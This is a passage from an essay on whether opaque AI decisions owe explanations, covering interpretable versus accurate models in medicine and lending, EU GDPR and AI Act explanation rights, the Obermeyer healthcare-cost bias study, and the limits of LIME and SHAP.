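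Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a blanket preference for accuracy may be a "lethal prejudice" too, using London's phrase against him. In the screening example that illustrated London's argument, the opaque system found 95 of 100 cases and the interpretable one found 88. Suppose doctors would miss all these cases without help, and follow every correct warning from the interpretable system. The opaque system then saves fewer patients if doctors dismiss more than seven of its 95 correct warnings. That could easily happen, given how often people overruled good advice in the experiments.

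But doctors might also dismiss correct warnings from a system they understand. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a review, warns against assuming that an interpretable model will improve trust, acceptance or reliance. The experiment with neurosurgeons doesn't settle the matter, because it added explanations to an opaque system and didn't test an interpretable one. A trial that gave some doctors the opaque system and others the interpretable one, and compared their patients' outcomes, would answer the question. Until then, Hatherley and colleagues have a good objection to assuming that the more accurate system is better for patients, but they haven't shown that the interpretable one is better.

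### What doctors can learn from a system

A doctor who can follow a system's reasoning may also become a better doctor. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu call this critical engagement in their 2026 paper *Critical Engagement*. The doctor assesses the system's reasons as she would a colleague's and decides whether to change her mind. In their example, a doctor favours one treatment and the system recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates and finds that the patient's ethnic group has a higher genetic risk of a disease she had overlooked. An opaque system might have led her to the same treatment, but she would have learned nothing she could use with her next patient.

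The benefit can extend to medical knowledge in general. Lim and colleagues cite research on a treatment for cardiac arrest that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. An AI model linked patients' outcomes to creatinine, a substance in the blood that doctors measure to check the kidneys. Researchers then included creatinine in a new score for deciding who should receive the treatment.

With an opaque system, the doctor in the example faces a dilemma. If she keeps to her own view, she knowingly chooses what is probably the worse treatment. Lim and colleagues say that if she follows the system, she sacrifices some of her integrity by acting against her own judgment without knowing why it is wrong. The claim about integrity is too strong, because a doctor who knows the system's record may no longer believe that her first choice is best. She then isn't acting against her judgment, even if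 she still can't say what was wrong with her original reasons.

Lim and colleagues count critical engagement as one benefit, which greater accuracy or speed could outweigh, and they don't conclude that medical AI must be transparent. Critical engagement takes time, for example, and there may be none in an emergency. They cite a study of children whose hearts had stopped, in which each extra minute before the ambulance arrived reduced the odds of surviving to leave hospital by 12 percent. Savulescu has also co-written defences of using opaque systems. The positions are compatible because a feature can make a system better without being required for its use.

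Lim and colleagues' argument also requires explanations that reflect how the system really works. They share the worry that a second model built to write justifications would defend bad decisions as persuasively as good ones. They also accept that existing methods may not be able to explain the most accurate systems faithfully. If so, a hospital can get critical engagement only by choosing a simpler and possibly less accurate model.

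### Keeping the system away from the final decision

Buijsman doesn't think that people should give up opaque AI until someone can explain it. What matters is that a person can explain the *final decision* without referring to the opaque system. This is possible if the system does some other part of the work. Buijsman gives three examples:

- **Sepsis.** A system suggests what might be wrong with a patient and which tests would reduce the uncertainty. Doctors then make the diagnosis from the test results, which they understand.
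- **Breast cancer screening.** A radiologist and an AI system examine each scan independently. If either suspects cancer, the woman has further tests, and doctors make any diagnosis from those.
- **Health insurance.** A system scores claims and the company automatically pays those that score well. An employee examines the rest without any help from AI, so a person has made every rejection and can give reasons for it.

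*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a large hiring experiment with a similar division of work. The experiment randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters used the interview and a standardised test to decide whom to hire. The AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, although professional recruiters had not expected them to do better. The AI collected evidence, and the recruiters who judged it could say what in an applicant's answers had persuaded them.

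The insurance example is easy to adapt to the loan. The bank could automatically lend to everyone with an estimated default risk below 10 percent and pass the other applications to loan officers, who would not see the estimates. The woman whose estimate is 30 percent would then get her answer from someone who had read her file. If the officer refused her, he could tell her that her debt payments take up half her income, and she could reply that she will finish paying off one of the debts next month. If he found her debts manageable, she would get the loan.

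The officer must not see the estimate. If he saw 30 percent first, he could easily find something in her file to justify a refusal, and he might sincerely believe that this was his reason. Buijsman's proposal therefore requires that the officer's reasons be the ones that led to the refusal, whereas on other views a good justification is enough.

The proposal counts against the bank's present practice, in which the model's estimate decides the matter and an officer sends the letter. It also counts against showing the officer the estimate and asking her to confirm or overrule it, which is how many institutions understand human oversight. The same problem would arise in a court that gives a judge an opaque prediction that a defendant will reoffend, or in a hospital whose system names a diagnosis for a doctor to approve, because in each case the output is nearly the same as the final decision.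 Buijsman treats this as a strong reason to look for another arrangement, not as an absolute ban.

### What the proposal costs

In the loan example, the new arrangement sends the hardest cases to the bank's officers, who predict default less accurately than the model. Suppose 300 of the applicants sent to officers would repay. The model would refuse 60 of them, and the officers would refuse 75 while making just as many bad loans. Fifteen more people would then go without a loan so that everyone refused could be given a reason. Buijsman admits that if an opaque system still leads to better results, there is no outcome-based argument against it. The bank would have to defend the new arrangement on procedural grounds, such as applicants' interest in planning or in contesting a refusal.

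Combining the two judgments might avoid some of this loss. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that people and AI are more accurate together when they judge independently and someone combines their answers afterwards. This supports keeping the model's estimate from the officer while he decides. But if the bank averaged the two estimates and refused the applicant on that basis, the officer could explain only his own estimate.

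The model would still affect who gets a loan. Suppose it sends 10 percent of creditworthy white applicants and 20 percent of creditworthy Black applicants to the officers, who wrongly refuse one in five of those they see from each group. Then 2 percent of the creditworthy white applicants and 4 percent of the creditworthy Black applicants go without loans. The officers have treated both groups alike and can explain each refusal, but they can't explain why creditworthy Black applicants were twice as likely to be sent to them. The bank could discover this difference by comparing how often the model sends each group to an officer.

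Officers may also guess that anyone referred to them has scored badly. The bank could make a referral a weaker sign of a bad score by also sending officers some files that the model would have approved. Automatic loan approvals need attention too, because a borrower who can't repay may be worse off than if the bank had refused her. Insurance is different because, as Buijsman says, nobody needs to contest an approved claim.

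### When no person makes the final decision

If the bank let the model send the refusals itself, the decisions would be as accurate as the model and nobody could misuse its advice, so Buijsman's argument about reliance would no longer apply. The evidence behind that argument can also be used to argue for removing people. In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), Collins points out that the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment were right about 74 percent of the time, while the system they used would have been right 85 percent of the time on its own. He concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of looking for ways to keep them attentive.

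That conclusion fits the experiment better than most hiring or lending. The recruiters had to predict a score on a maths test, so there was a right answer, and nobody expected them to consider anything else. A loan officer may have information that the model lacks, such as an employer's promise of a permanent contract. Removing him improves the results only if he introduces more errors than he corrects, and a bank can check this by counting both in past cases.

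Buijsman's second outcome-based argument is that explanations help institutions improve over time by correcting their mistakes. This applies even if no person is involved in the original decision. Explanations let a refused applicant challenge the bank's reasoning as well as its data, and they can show engineers why a model failed. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the shape and colour made the cause easy to guess, but the causes of many errors are harder to guess. Buijsman concedes that hoping for targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking, since developers often can do little except retrain a model on different data.

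Whether this benefit outweighs a loss of accuracy depends on its size. Suppose again that an opaque model wrongly refuses 30 of every 1,000 creditworthy applicants and a readable one wrongly refuses 50. If explanations are the only way to win an appeal, the readable model does better once more than 20 of those 50 people appeal successfully. That is a lot to expect of people who have just been refused a loan. Some applicants wrongly refused by the opaque model would also win appeals by correcting errors in their data, so the readable model would need even more successful appeals. But if the bank used each successful appeal to improve the readable model, the 50 would fall over the years, and a comparison made only when the bank chose its model would miss this.

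## Whether the explanation that is owed can be given

An explanation helps a refused applicant win an appeal only if it is true, and the bank can give her a true one only if someone can find out why she was refused. Vredenburgh's right to an explanation depends on this, because it applies only if providing explanations is not too burdensome. Several philosophers doubt that this condition is met, at least for the explanations most useful to the people who receive them.

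### Criteria that emerge during the decision

In a 2026 article, Cordasco and Véliz argue that an explanation serves informed self-advocacy, the interest behind Vredenburgh's right, only if it is *reliable* and *verifiable*. An explanation is reliable if it tracks the truth and verifiable if someone else can check it independently. In some decisions these requirements conflict with accuracy. They call such decisions open-ended, because nobody can set the right criteria in advance and the people deciding have to discover them.

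Suppose a museum is appointing its first head of digital projects. The hiring committee agrees to award up to 100 points for experience, qualifications and references. Ana gets 82 points and Ben gets 76. During the interviews, the committee realises that the museum's curators and programmers hardly understand each other, and that Ben is very good at explaining each group to the other. The committee hadn't listed this skill because nobody knew the job required it. It appoints Ben, who is the better choice.

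When Ana asks why, the committee tells her that Ben seemed better at bringing the two groups together. This may not be the real reason. The members may simply have liked him, and people are often wrong about why they prefer someone. Even if the explanation is true, Ana can't check it, because she wasn't at his interview. If the committee had bound itself to the points, it could have given the losing candidate a true explanation that was easy to check, 82 points against 76, but the museum would have appointed the wrong person.

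Cordasco and Véliz think AI systems involve the same kind of trade-off. A hiring program that used only the museum's list would be easy to explain. One that found its own patterns in thousands of earlier appointments might choose better people, but for reasons nobody could state or check. They conclude that requiring what they call thick explanation would systematically make decisions worse, so the interest in self-advocacy can't support a general right to such explanation.

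The argument is strongest for decisions made only once. The museum can't use what it learned in the interviews to write a better list beforehand. But a bank judges thousands of similar applications, so it can use a program to find which facts predicted repayment in last year's loans, and apply those findings as readable rules this year. Caruana and colleagues did something similar for pneumonia, with little or no loss of accuracy. If a bank can do the same, it can still explain criteria that it discovered from data.

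A loss of accuracy may also be tolerable. If points systems led to a slightly worse appointment in one case in fifty, candidates might accept that in exchange for knowing where they stood, but they probably wouldn't if it were one in three. The size of the loss has to be measured for each kind of decision.

Cordasco and Véliz still think that organisations sometimes owe people thick explanations, but on grounds of legality, fairness and trust. For example, an employer accused of rejecting a woman because she was pregnant should be able to show what it relied on, even if unrestricted judgment finds better staff. If the museum had told candidates that points would decide, it treated Ana unfairly by dropping them without telling her. And employees may stop trusting a manager who never says why they missed a promotion. These grounds apply to particular decisions, so they support several separate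 duties rather than one general right. In lending, a ban on racial discrimination could be enough to create such a duty.

### Whether impossibility is an excuse

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. They accept that explanations sometimes have important moral functions but want a more precise account of when and why.

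The loan illustrates all three complaints. If the bank has confused the applicant with someone else, a copy of her file would reveal the mistake, so she doesn't need an explanation of the model. If she wants to know exactly what produced the 30 percent, the bank can't tell her. If the model wrongly refuses twice as many creditworthy Black applicants as white ones, explaining one refusal is a poor way to expose this, because the pattern appears only across many cases.

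A right can be worth having even if most people don't need it. Many defendants would get the same verdict without a lawyer, but nobody can reliably tell which ones in advance. Similarly, an applicant often can't tell whether she needs an explanation until she has seen it. The complaint about targeting shows that somebody should also examine the bank's decisions as a whole, which is compatible with explaining each one.

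A more serious objection is that the explanation may be impossible to give, since nobody can have a duty to do what can't be done. In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) draws on philosophical work about explanation to argue that the kind people have reason to want is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. Taylor recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead, to get the benefits people hoped explanations would bring. That could protect applicants from a biased or inaccurate model, but it wouldn't tell the woman what to change before she applies again.

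The bank also chose a model it can't explain. A builder who plasters over the wiring before an inspection can't avoid the inspection by saying that the wires are hidden. If the bank could have used a readable model, its inability to explain this one is a reason against its choice of model, not against the right to an explanation. Switching may make its decisions less accurate, so the argument returns to what the bank would have to give up.

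Vredenburgh's best answer lets the bank keep its model, because *The Right to Explanation* defends a right to an explanation of the bank's rules, not of each output. Testing altered applications can reveal such rules even in an opaque model. Suppose an auditor deletes the credit card debt from 10,000 past applications, and the model's estimate falls in 9,300 of them. The bank can publish that, with everything else unchanged, clearing such debt lowers the estimate for about 93 percent of these applicants. The statement is true, and another auditor can repeat the test. The model remains as accurate as before because it hasn't changed.

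The refused applicant may still be one of the other 7 percent. The answer also works less well for the museum, which hadn't yet discovered its most important criterion and so couldn't have published it. The museum could only have told candidates what the job was for, who would decide, and that the committee might consider things that weren't on the list.

### What European data protection law requires

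The European Union has written a version of this right into law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with her explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or on consent, she can ask for a human to intervene, give her own view and contest the decision. She can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

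The word "solely" does not seem to exclude the bank's model, even though a loan officer sends the refusal. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the rule broadly. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that producing a credit score already counts as an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. The bank draws strongly on the model's estimate, because it refuses everyone above 20 percent.

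In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The agency sent her a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that this didn't explain enough. The agency sent nothing more, and Vienna's city council declined to enforce the ruling, so CK went back to court.

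The Vienna court that heard her case noticed that the information she had received described her credit as very good, although the phone company had turned her down for bad credit. The court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should give her the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert thought the agency should also list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

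The CJEU held that CK had a "genuine right to an explanation". The agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, briefly and in plain language, so that she could understand which of her data it had used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse an organisation from explaining it. The CJEU added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far different data would have changed her result.

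On this interpretation, an explanation that leaves out most of a model's workings could pass the legal test, even though a complete account of them would fail. A bank with an opaque model can also exactly follow the suggestion about different data. It can enter the woman's application again with 6,000 euros less debt and find that her estimate falls from 30 to 24 percent. With another year in her present job as well, it might fall to 18 percent, and she would get the loan.

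An article in Tech Policy Press argues that a right to explanation is feasible only if the model is interpretable, because post hoc explanations merely approximate what an opaque model does. This is a good objection to a second program's account of why the model produced 30 percent, but it doesn't apply to the figures of 24 and 18, which come from the model itself.

The applicant can learn from these figures how she could get the loan, but not whether the bank is right to consider how long she has been in her job. The bank also chooses which changes to try, so she won't learn whether her postcode raised the estimate unless the bank tries a different postcode and reports the result.

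### Explanations that the recipient can't check

In *A Procedural Sedative*, Metikoš (2025) fears that the ruling will mainly calm people down, and complains that they have "a right to an explanation, not a right to an accurate explanation". Organisations write the explanations themselves, although they have an interest in avoiding blame. They needn't disclose technical material, so outsiders may find it almost impossible to test what they say.

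This goes slightly too far as a description of the law. The CJEU required the agency to describe what it *actually* applied, and to explain why the result it reported to CK differed from the one that lost her the contract. A false explanation would therefore breach the duty.

A person who receives a false explanation usually can't tell that it is false. CK's case looked suspicious because a good score doesn't fit with a refusal. If the agency had sent her a low score and a plausible but false reason, she would have had no sign that anything was wrong. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to check whether the decision was based on what the agency told her. The CJEU answered by stating the agency's duty to explain. It confirmed that she could check her personal data, but it didn't give her the formula or the other people's scores that the expert had wanted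 for checking the explanation. In Cordasco and Véliz's terms, the law requires the explanation to be reliable but does much less to make it verifiable.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) points out that explanations under EU law are meant to help people contest decisions, but the law doesn't specify why contesting them is valuable. It might correct errors, let people take part, build trust or show respect. The paper distinguishes *faithful* explanations, which reveal how a system functions, from merely plausible ones. An explanation meant to correct errors has to be faithful, but Metikoš fears that a merely plausible one might succeed in building trust. Research shows that people can value a procedure that seems fair even if they have no influence on the result, which makes them easier to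 manipulate.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it didn't have to tell CK more because its method was a trade secret. Austrian law supported this, since it generally denied people access to their data if that would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion. An organisation that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data.

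This is a sensible way to deal with secrecy. A judge can compare the agency's explanation with its formula without showing the formula to competitors, and so do some of the checking that CK can't do herself. This helps less if the secret is a neural network, because the judge would receive millions of numbers and need an expert to test the model, much as the auditor did with the credit card debts.

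The procedure also takes time. Metikoš points out that data protection authorities already have too much work, so companies can use the procedure to delay. CK's case concerned a phone contract worth 10 euros a month, and more than five years passed between the ruling of October 2019 and the CJEU's judgment. Few people would wait that long to find out why they were refused a phone contract. Trade secrets caused only part of the delay, since the CJEU suspended the case for over a year while it dealt with SCHUFA.

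### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives people a further right. A person can demand an explanation from an organisation that has used a high-risk AI system to make a decision about her. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

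*Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, describes which systems the duty to explain covers. They include programs that screen job applicants, decide university admissions, assess creditworthiness, set prices for life and health insurance, or judge claims for public benefits. Safety components of critical infrastructure and programs that detect financial fraud are exempt.

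Lawmakers deliberately made Article 86 broader than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. It can apply even if a person seriously considered the case, as long as the decision rests mainly on the system's output. This matters in courts, where most AI assists judges instead of replacing them, as Metikoš and van Domselaar note. Sweden, for example, uses OxRec to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. The GDPR's right would cover only a "robot judge". But Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the loan applicant would probably still rely on the GDPR.

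Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision and of the system's part in it. The bank might say that it refused her because her estimate was 30 percent and it refuses everyone above 20. It is unclear whether the "main elements" of the decision also include whatever raised her estimate to 30. Metikoš hopes that courts will require interpretable models and give critical outsiders as much access as possible, but accepts that courts would have to radically change how they interpret such rights.

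The date from which Article 86 applies is also unclear. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, such as credit scoring and hiring programs, until 2 December 2027. It didn't mention Article 86, and according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the changes don't affect the starting dates of obligations they don't specifically address. Formally, then, Article 86 has applied since August 2026.

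People probably can't use the right to an explanation under Article 86 yet, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts organisations that use high-risk systems already on the market or in service by then, unless the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the exemption means a private employer or bank that keeps an old model unchanged may never have to give an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR still applies.

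*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, makes the practical case for the right. It argues that companies can more easily treat consumers unfairly because only the companies know how they score people. BEUC considers an explanation the minimum people need to detect mistakes, identify unfair practices and seek redress. This is convincing for mistakes about an individual, since she often knows things about herself that the company got wrong, but less so for discrimination, which she can rarely detect from her own case.

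BEUC also wants the EU to connect the right to an explanation with the right to complain to an authority. This could answer part of Metikoš's criticism, because the authority could then test whether the explanation was true. Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt, however, that the AI Act's right to complain is strong enough to count as a legal remedy. An applicant would be no better off if the authority merely filed her complaint.

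### From a legal duty to a moral one

European law provides some evidence that a modest duty to explain can be met in practice. Courts and legislators have described explanations that a bank could give even with an opaque model, such as which data it used and what would have changed the result. But the CJEU can rule that complexity is no excuse without making a complex model any easier to understand. Better evidence would come from checking whether the explanations that companies actually send are true.

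The legal duty is also weaker than the moral claim that using AI is wrong, whatever good it does, unless someone can explain how it works. The CJEU doesn't require a full explanation of the workings, and under the GDPR courts must balance people's right to information against other rights. The law therefore gives little support to the view that opaque lending is always wrong, and is closer to Vredenburgh's more modest right.

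A law granting a right to an explanation can't show that people would have a moral right to one without it. Lawmakers may have created the right because it is an easy way to catch careless companies, or they may have been mistaken. Nor does the lack of a legal right show that people have no moral right. Imagine two job applicants whom recruiters reject mainly because of a program's score. The first applies in November 2027, and the second applies in January 2028 to a company using a program that has just come onto the market. Only the second is likely to have a right under Article 86, although both have the same interest in knowing why they didn't get the job. If withholding an explanation wrongs the second applicant, it wrongs the first as well, and the only difference is that the second company is also breaking the law.

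## Whether an explanation is enough to judge a use

Suppose the bank gives the refused applicant a true and complete explanation, and she understands all of it. She may still be unable to tell whether the bank was right to refuse her, because someone can know exactly how a rule works without knowing whether it is good.

### A transparent rule that is wrong

Babic and colleagues imagine a simple algorithm that places patients in a queue for donated organs. Everyone can see how it works. It properly weighs factors that society accepts, except that it cuts a patient's chance of a fair place by a tenth if she drives a red sports car. Anyone who learned this would trust the algorithm less, so Babic and colleagues conclude that understanding a system is not sufficient for trusting it.

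In a note, they accept that understanding can be enough for *distrust*. Someone who reads the clause about cars can reject the algorithm without statistics on who gets an organ. She only has to know that a patient's car has nothing to do with who should get an organ. Other clauses are harder to judge. A rule that gave fewer points to patients over 70 would be just as clear, but to say whether it was wrong, she would need medical facts about survival and a view about fairness between young and old people.

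The clause about cars would be hard to find from results alone. Suppose half of all patients get an organ, but only 45 percent of those with red sports cars do. A hospital would need records of about 800 such patients to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, and someone would first have to think of comparing them with other patients.

This supports an exception that two of these philosophers had made earlier. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue against a general requirement that medical AI be explained. But for a system that allocates scarce dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model, even a less accurate one, so that people can see the procedure and the reasons for it in advance. Seeing the rule lets people look for clauses that shouldn't be there, though it doesn't make the rule fair.

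### Whether anyone should do the task

An explanation of how a model does a task also doesn't show whether anyone should do that task. In a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus argue that a more accurate model for predicting crime would not resolve many of the ethical concerns about policing. For example, many officers don't live in the neighbourhoods they police and may not feel invested in them. A perfect explanation of the model would not change this either.

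Kusner and Loftus describe two warning signs that an algorithm is the wrong remedy. One is that earlier attempts to correct a bias failed because people strategically changed their behaviour. The other is that a characteristic such as ethnic origin influences nearly all the available information.

A true explanation of a model's output can be misleading. A parole board might learn that a model rated a prisoner as dangerous because he had many previous offences, which sounds like a good reason. But Kusner and Loftus point out that the number of offences on someone's record can reflect racial bias in policing, or plea bargaining, in which defendants plead guilty in return for a lighter sentence. The board would have to study the police and the courts to find out what the number means, because it could not learn this from the model.

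### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

A case from American healthcare shows how a model can be unfair even if every reason for its outputs looks sensible. Hospitals and insurers use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if the algorithm gave them a risk score above the 97th percentile.

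At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The algorithm did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care cost 5,147 dollars for Black patients and 4,995 for white patients. But Black patients' care cost 1,801 dollars a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health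 system and discrimination by doctors. Because less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, an accurate forecast of costs underestimated Black patients' needs.

The researchers found the disparity by comparing patients' scores with their health, and they could explain it because they knew the developer had trained the algorithm to predict costs. To see how much the training target mattered, they trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target, and looked at the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

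| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from costs to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new target that combined health and costs cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. Finding and reducing the bias did not require following the algorithm's calculations.

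An explanation of one patient's score would probably not have revealed the problem. It might have listed her earlier bills, diagnoses and prescriptions, which all seem relevant, and correctly stated that the algorithm did not use her race. A doctor who saw that low bills had reduced a very sick patient's score might still have become suspicious, remembering that she often couldn't take time off work for appointments. But one such case would not establish a racial pattern. Doctors who reviewed patients individually, with information from their medical records, corrected only a small part of the bias.

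The case supports London and Krishnan's view that people can find unfairness by examining results, but it also shows that they have to examine the right ones. The most obvious test was whether the algorithm forecast costs accurately for both races, and it did. The unfairness appeared only when researchers compared its scores with something it had not been trained to predict.

Supporters of transparency can reply that these researchers had unusual access. Obermeyer and colleagues say that outsiders can often document a disparity but can only guess at its cause without the training data, the target and the prediction method. This is a good argument for developers to disclose how they make a model, which they can do even if nobody can follow its calculations.

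Knowing the target also doesn't settle whether it was the wrong one. The programme was partly meant to save money. If that had been its only purpose, predicting costs would have been a sensible way to choose patients, and critics would have had to object to the purpose. The same question arises with a bank's model, which might favour people who pay a lot of late fees if the developer trained it to predict profit instead of repayment. A list of the factors behind one refusal could look much the same with either target.

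### How LIME explains a single case

The explanations discussed so far have been perfect. But a bank with an opaque model can get only post hoc explanations, and the two leading methods for producing them are LIME and SHAP.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain why a model classified a text as it did, LIME goes through five steps:

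1. It represents the text in a form that people understand, as a list of the words it contains.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random.
3. It runs every copy through the opaque model and records the output.
4. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. It fits a simple formula to the outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few words.

The weights in this formula are the explanation. If *f* is the opaque model and *g* the simple formula, LIME looks for the *g* that makes this sum, taken over all the copies, as small as possible:

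sum of closeness × (output of *f* − output of *g*)²

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which features mattered, and it found more than 90 percent of those features. They also describe two limits. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, LIME can't discover this by greying out parts of the picture. And if the model's output curves sharply even near the case in question, there may be no weighted sum that describes it well. LIME can estimate how well its weighted sum fits and report that to the user.

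The result also depends on choices the user may not know about. Babic and Cohen point out that mathematics doesn't determine how to measure closeness or error, how simple the formula should be, or which kinds of formula count as understandable. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the procedure has several sources of uncertainty, so the explanation may not be trustworthy.

### Advice that leads to a second refusal

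A small calculation shows how a reasonable local explanation can mislead an applicant. Suppose a bank's model scores people by this formula, with all amounts in thousands of dollars:

score = income − debt² / 20

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 20. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20 scores 30 − 400/20 = 10, so the bank refuses her. Suppose nobody can see the formula, and a method like LIME uses a straight line to approximate it for cases very close to hers.

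At a debt of 20, the score rises by 2 for each thousand dollars she pays off, because the slope of debt²/20 is debt/10. She needs 10 more points, so by the straight line she would need to pay off 5,000 dollars, which would reduce her debt to 15.

| Debt | Score according to the straight line | True score | True result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | Refused |
| 19 | 12 | 11.95 | Refused |
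| 15 | 20 | 18.75 | Refused |
| 14 | 22 | 20.2 | Granted |

She pays off the 5,000 dollars, applies again and is refused again. Each thousand she repays raises her score by less than the one before, which the straight line doesn't capture. To get the loan, she has to reduce her debt to about 14.1 thousand dollars, the square root of 200.

The explanation was right that paying off debt would help, and it was nearly exact for a small repayment, but she needed to know about a large one. A method that used a wider range of debts could have given different advice. A line through the true scores at debts of 10 and 20 thousand falls by 1.5 per thousand, and by that line she would need to reduce her debt to about 13.3 thousand. Repaying that much would get her the loan, though it is slightly more than necessary. So whether the advice gets her the loan depends on which debts the method counts as "near"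 hers.

The bank could easily have avoided the mistake by entering a debt of 15 into the model before advising her. It would have seen the score of 18.75 without knowing the formula.

### How SHAP shares out credit

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Babic and colleagues illustrate the method with a shared taxi that costs 20 dollars. If Alice, who has a better customer rating, orders first, her ride costs 10 dollars and adding Bob costs another 10. If Bob orders first, his ride costs 15 dollars and adding Alice costs another 5. Each person's share is the average of their two amounts, so Alice pays (10 + 5)/2 = 7.50 dollars and Bob pays (10 + 15)/2 = 12.50 dollars.

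SHAP treats the facts about an applicant like the passengers. It starts from the model's average output, adds the facts about her one at a time, and credits each fact with the resulting change in the expected output. Because this change can depend on the order, SHAP averages it over all possible orders. The credits add up exactly to the difference between her score and the average. With 20 facts there are about a million combinations to consider, so SHAP usually estimates the credits.

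Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only way of sharing credit that meets three conditions: the credits add up to the model's output, a missing fact gets no credit, and a fact's credit doesn't fall if the model changes so that the fact contributes at least as much as before. These conditions are sensible for dividing credit, but they don't guarantee that an applicant can use the result to decide what to change.

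The loan formula shows why. The arithmetic is shorter if we compare the refused applicant with one other person instead of an average. Someone with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 scores 35, which is 25 more than she does. SHAP attributes 10 points of the gap to her lower income and 15 to her higher debt. Someone with an income of 45 and the same debt as her, 20, scores 25, and SHAP attributes the whole 15-point gap to income. From the second comparison, she might conclude that her debt doesn't matter, although reducing it to 14 would get her the loan.

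Both sets of credits correctly describe how she differs from the other person, but it is a mistake to read them as advice. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) found researchers making a similar mistake about clinical trials. The researchers took credits near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on a treatment's measured benefit.

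Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem is general for SHAP and similar methods applied to models as flexible as an ordinary neural network. Someone who knows only the credits can't be sure of doing better than random guessing at whether raising an input would raise or lower the output, or whether the input matters at all. The theorem concerns the worst case, and the methods do work for some models, such as purely linear ones. But the researchers also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out, as the bank should have done with the debt of 15.

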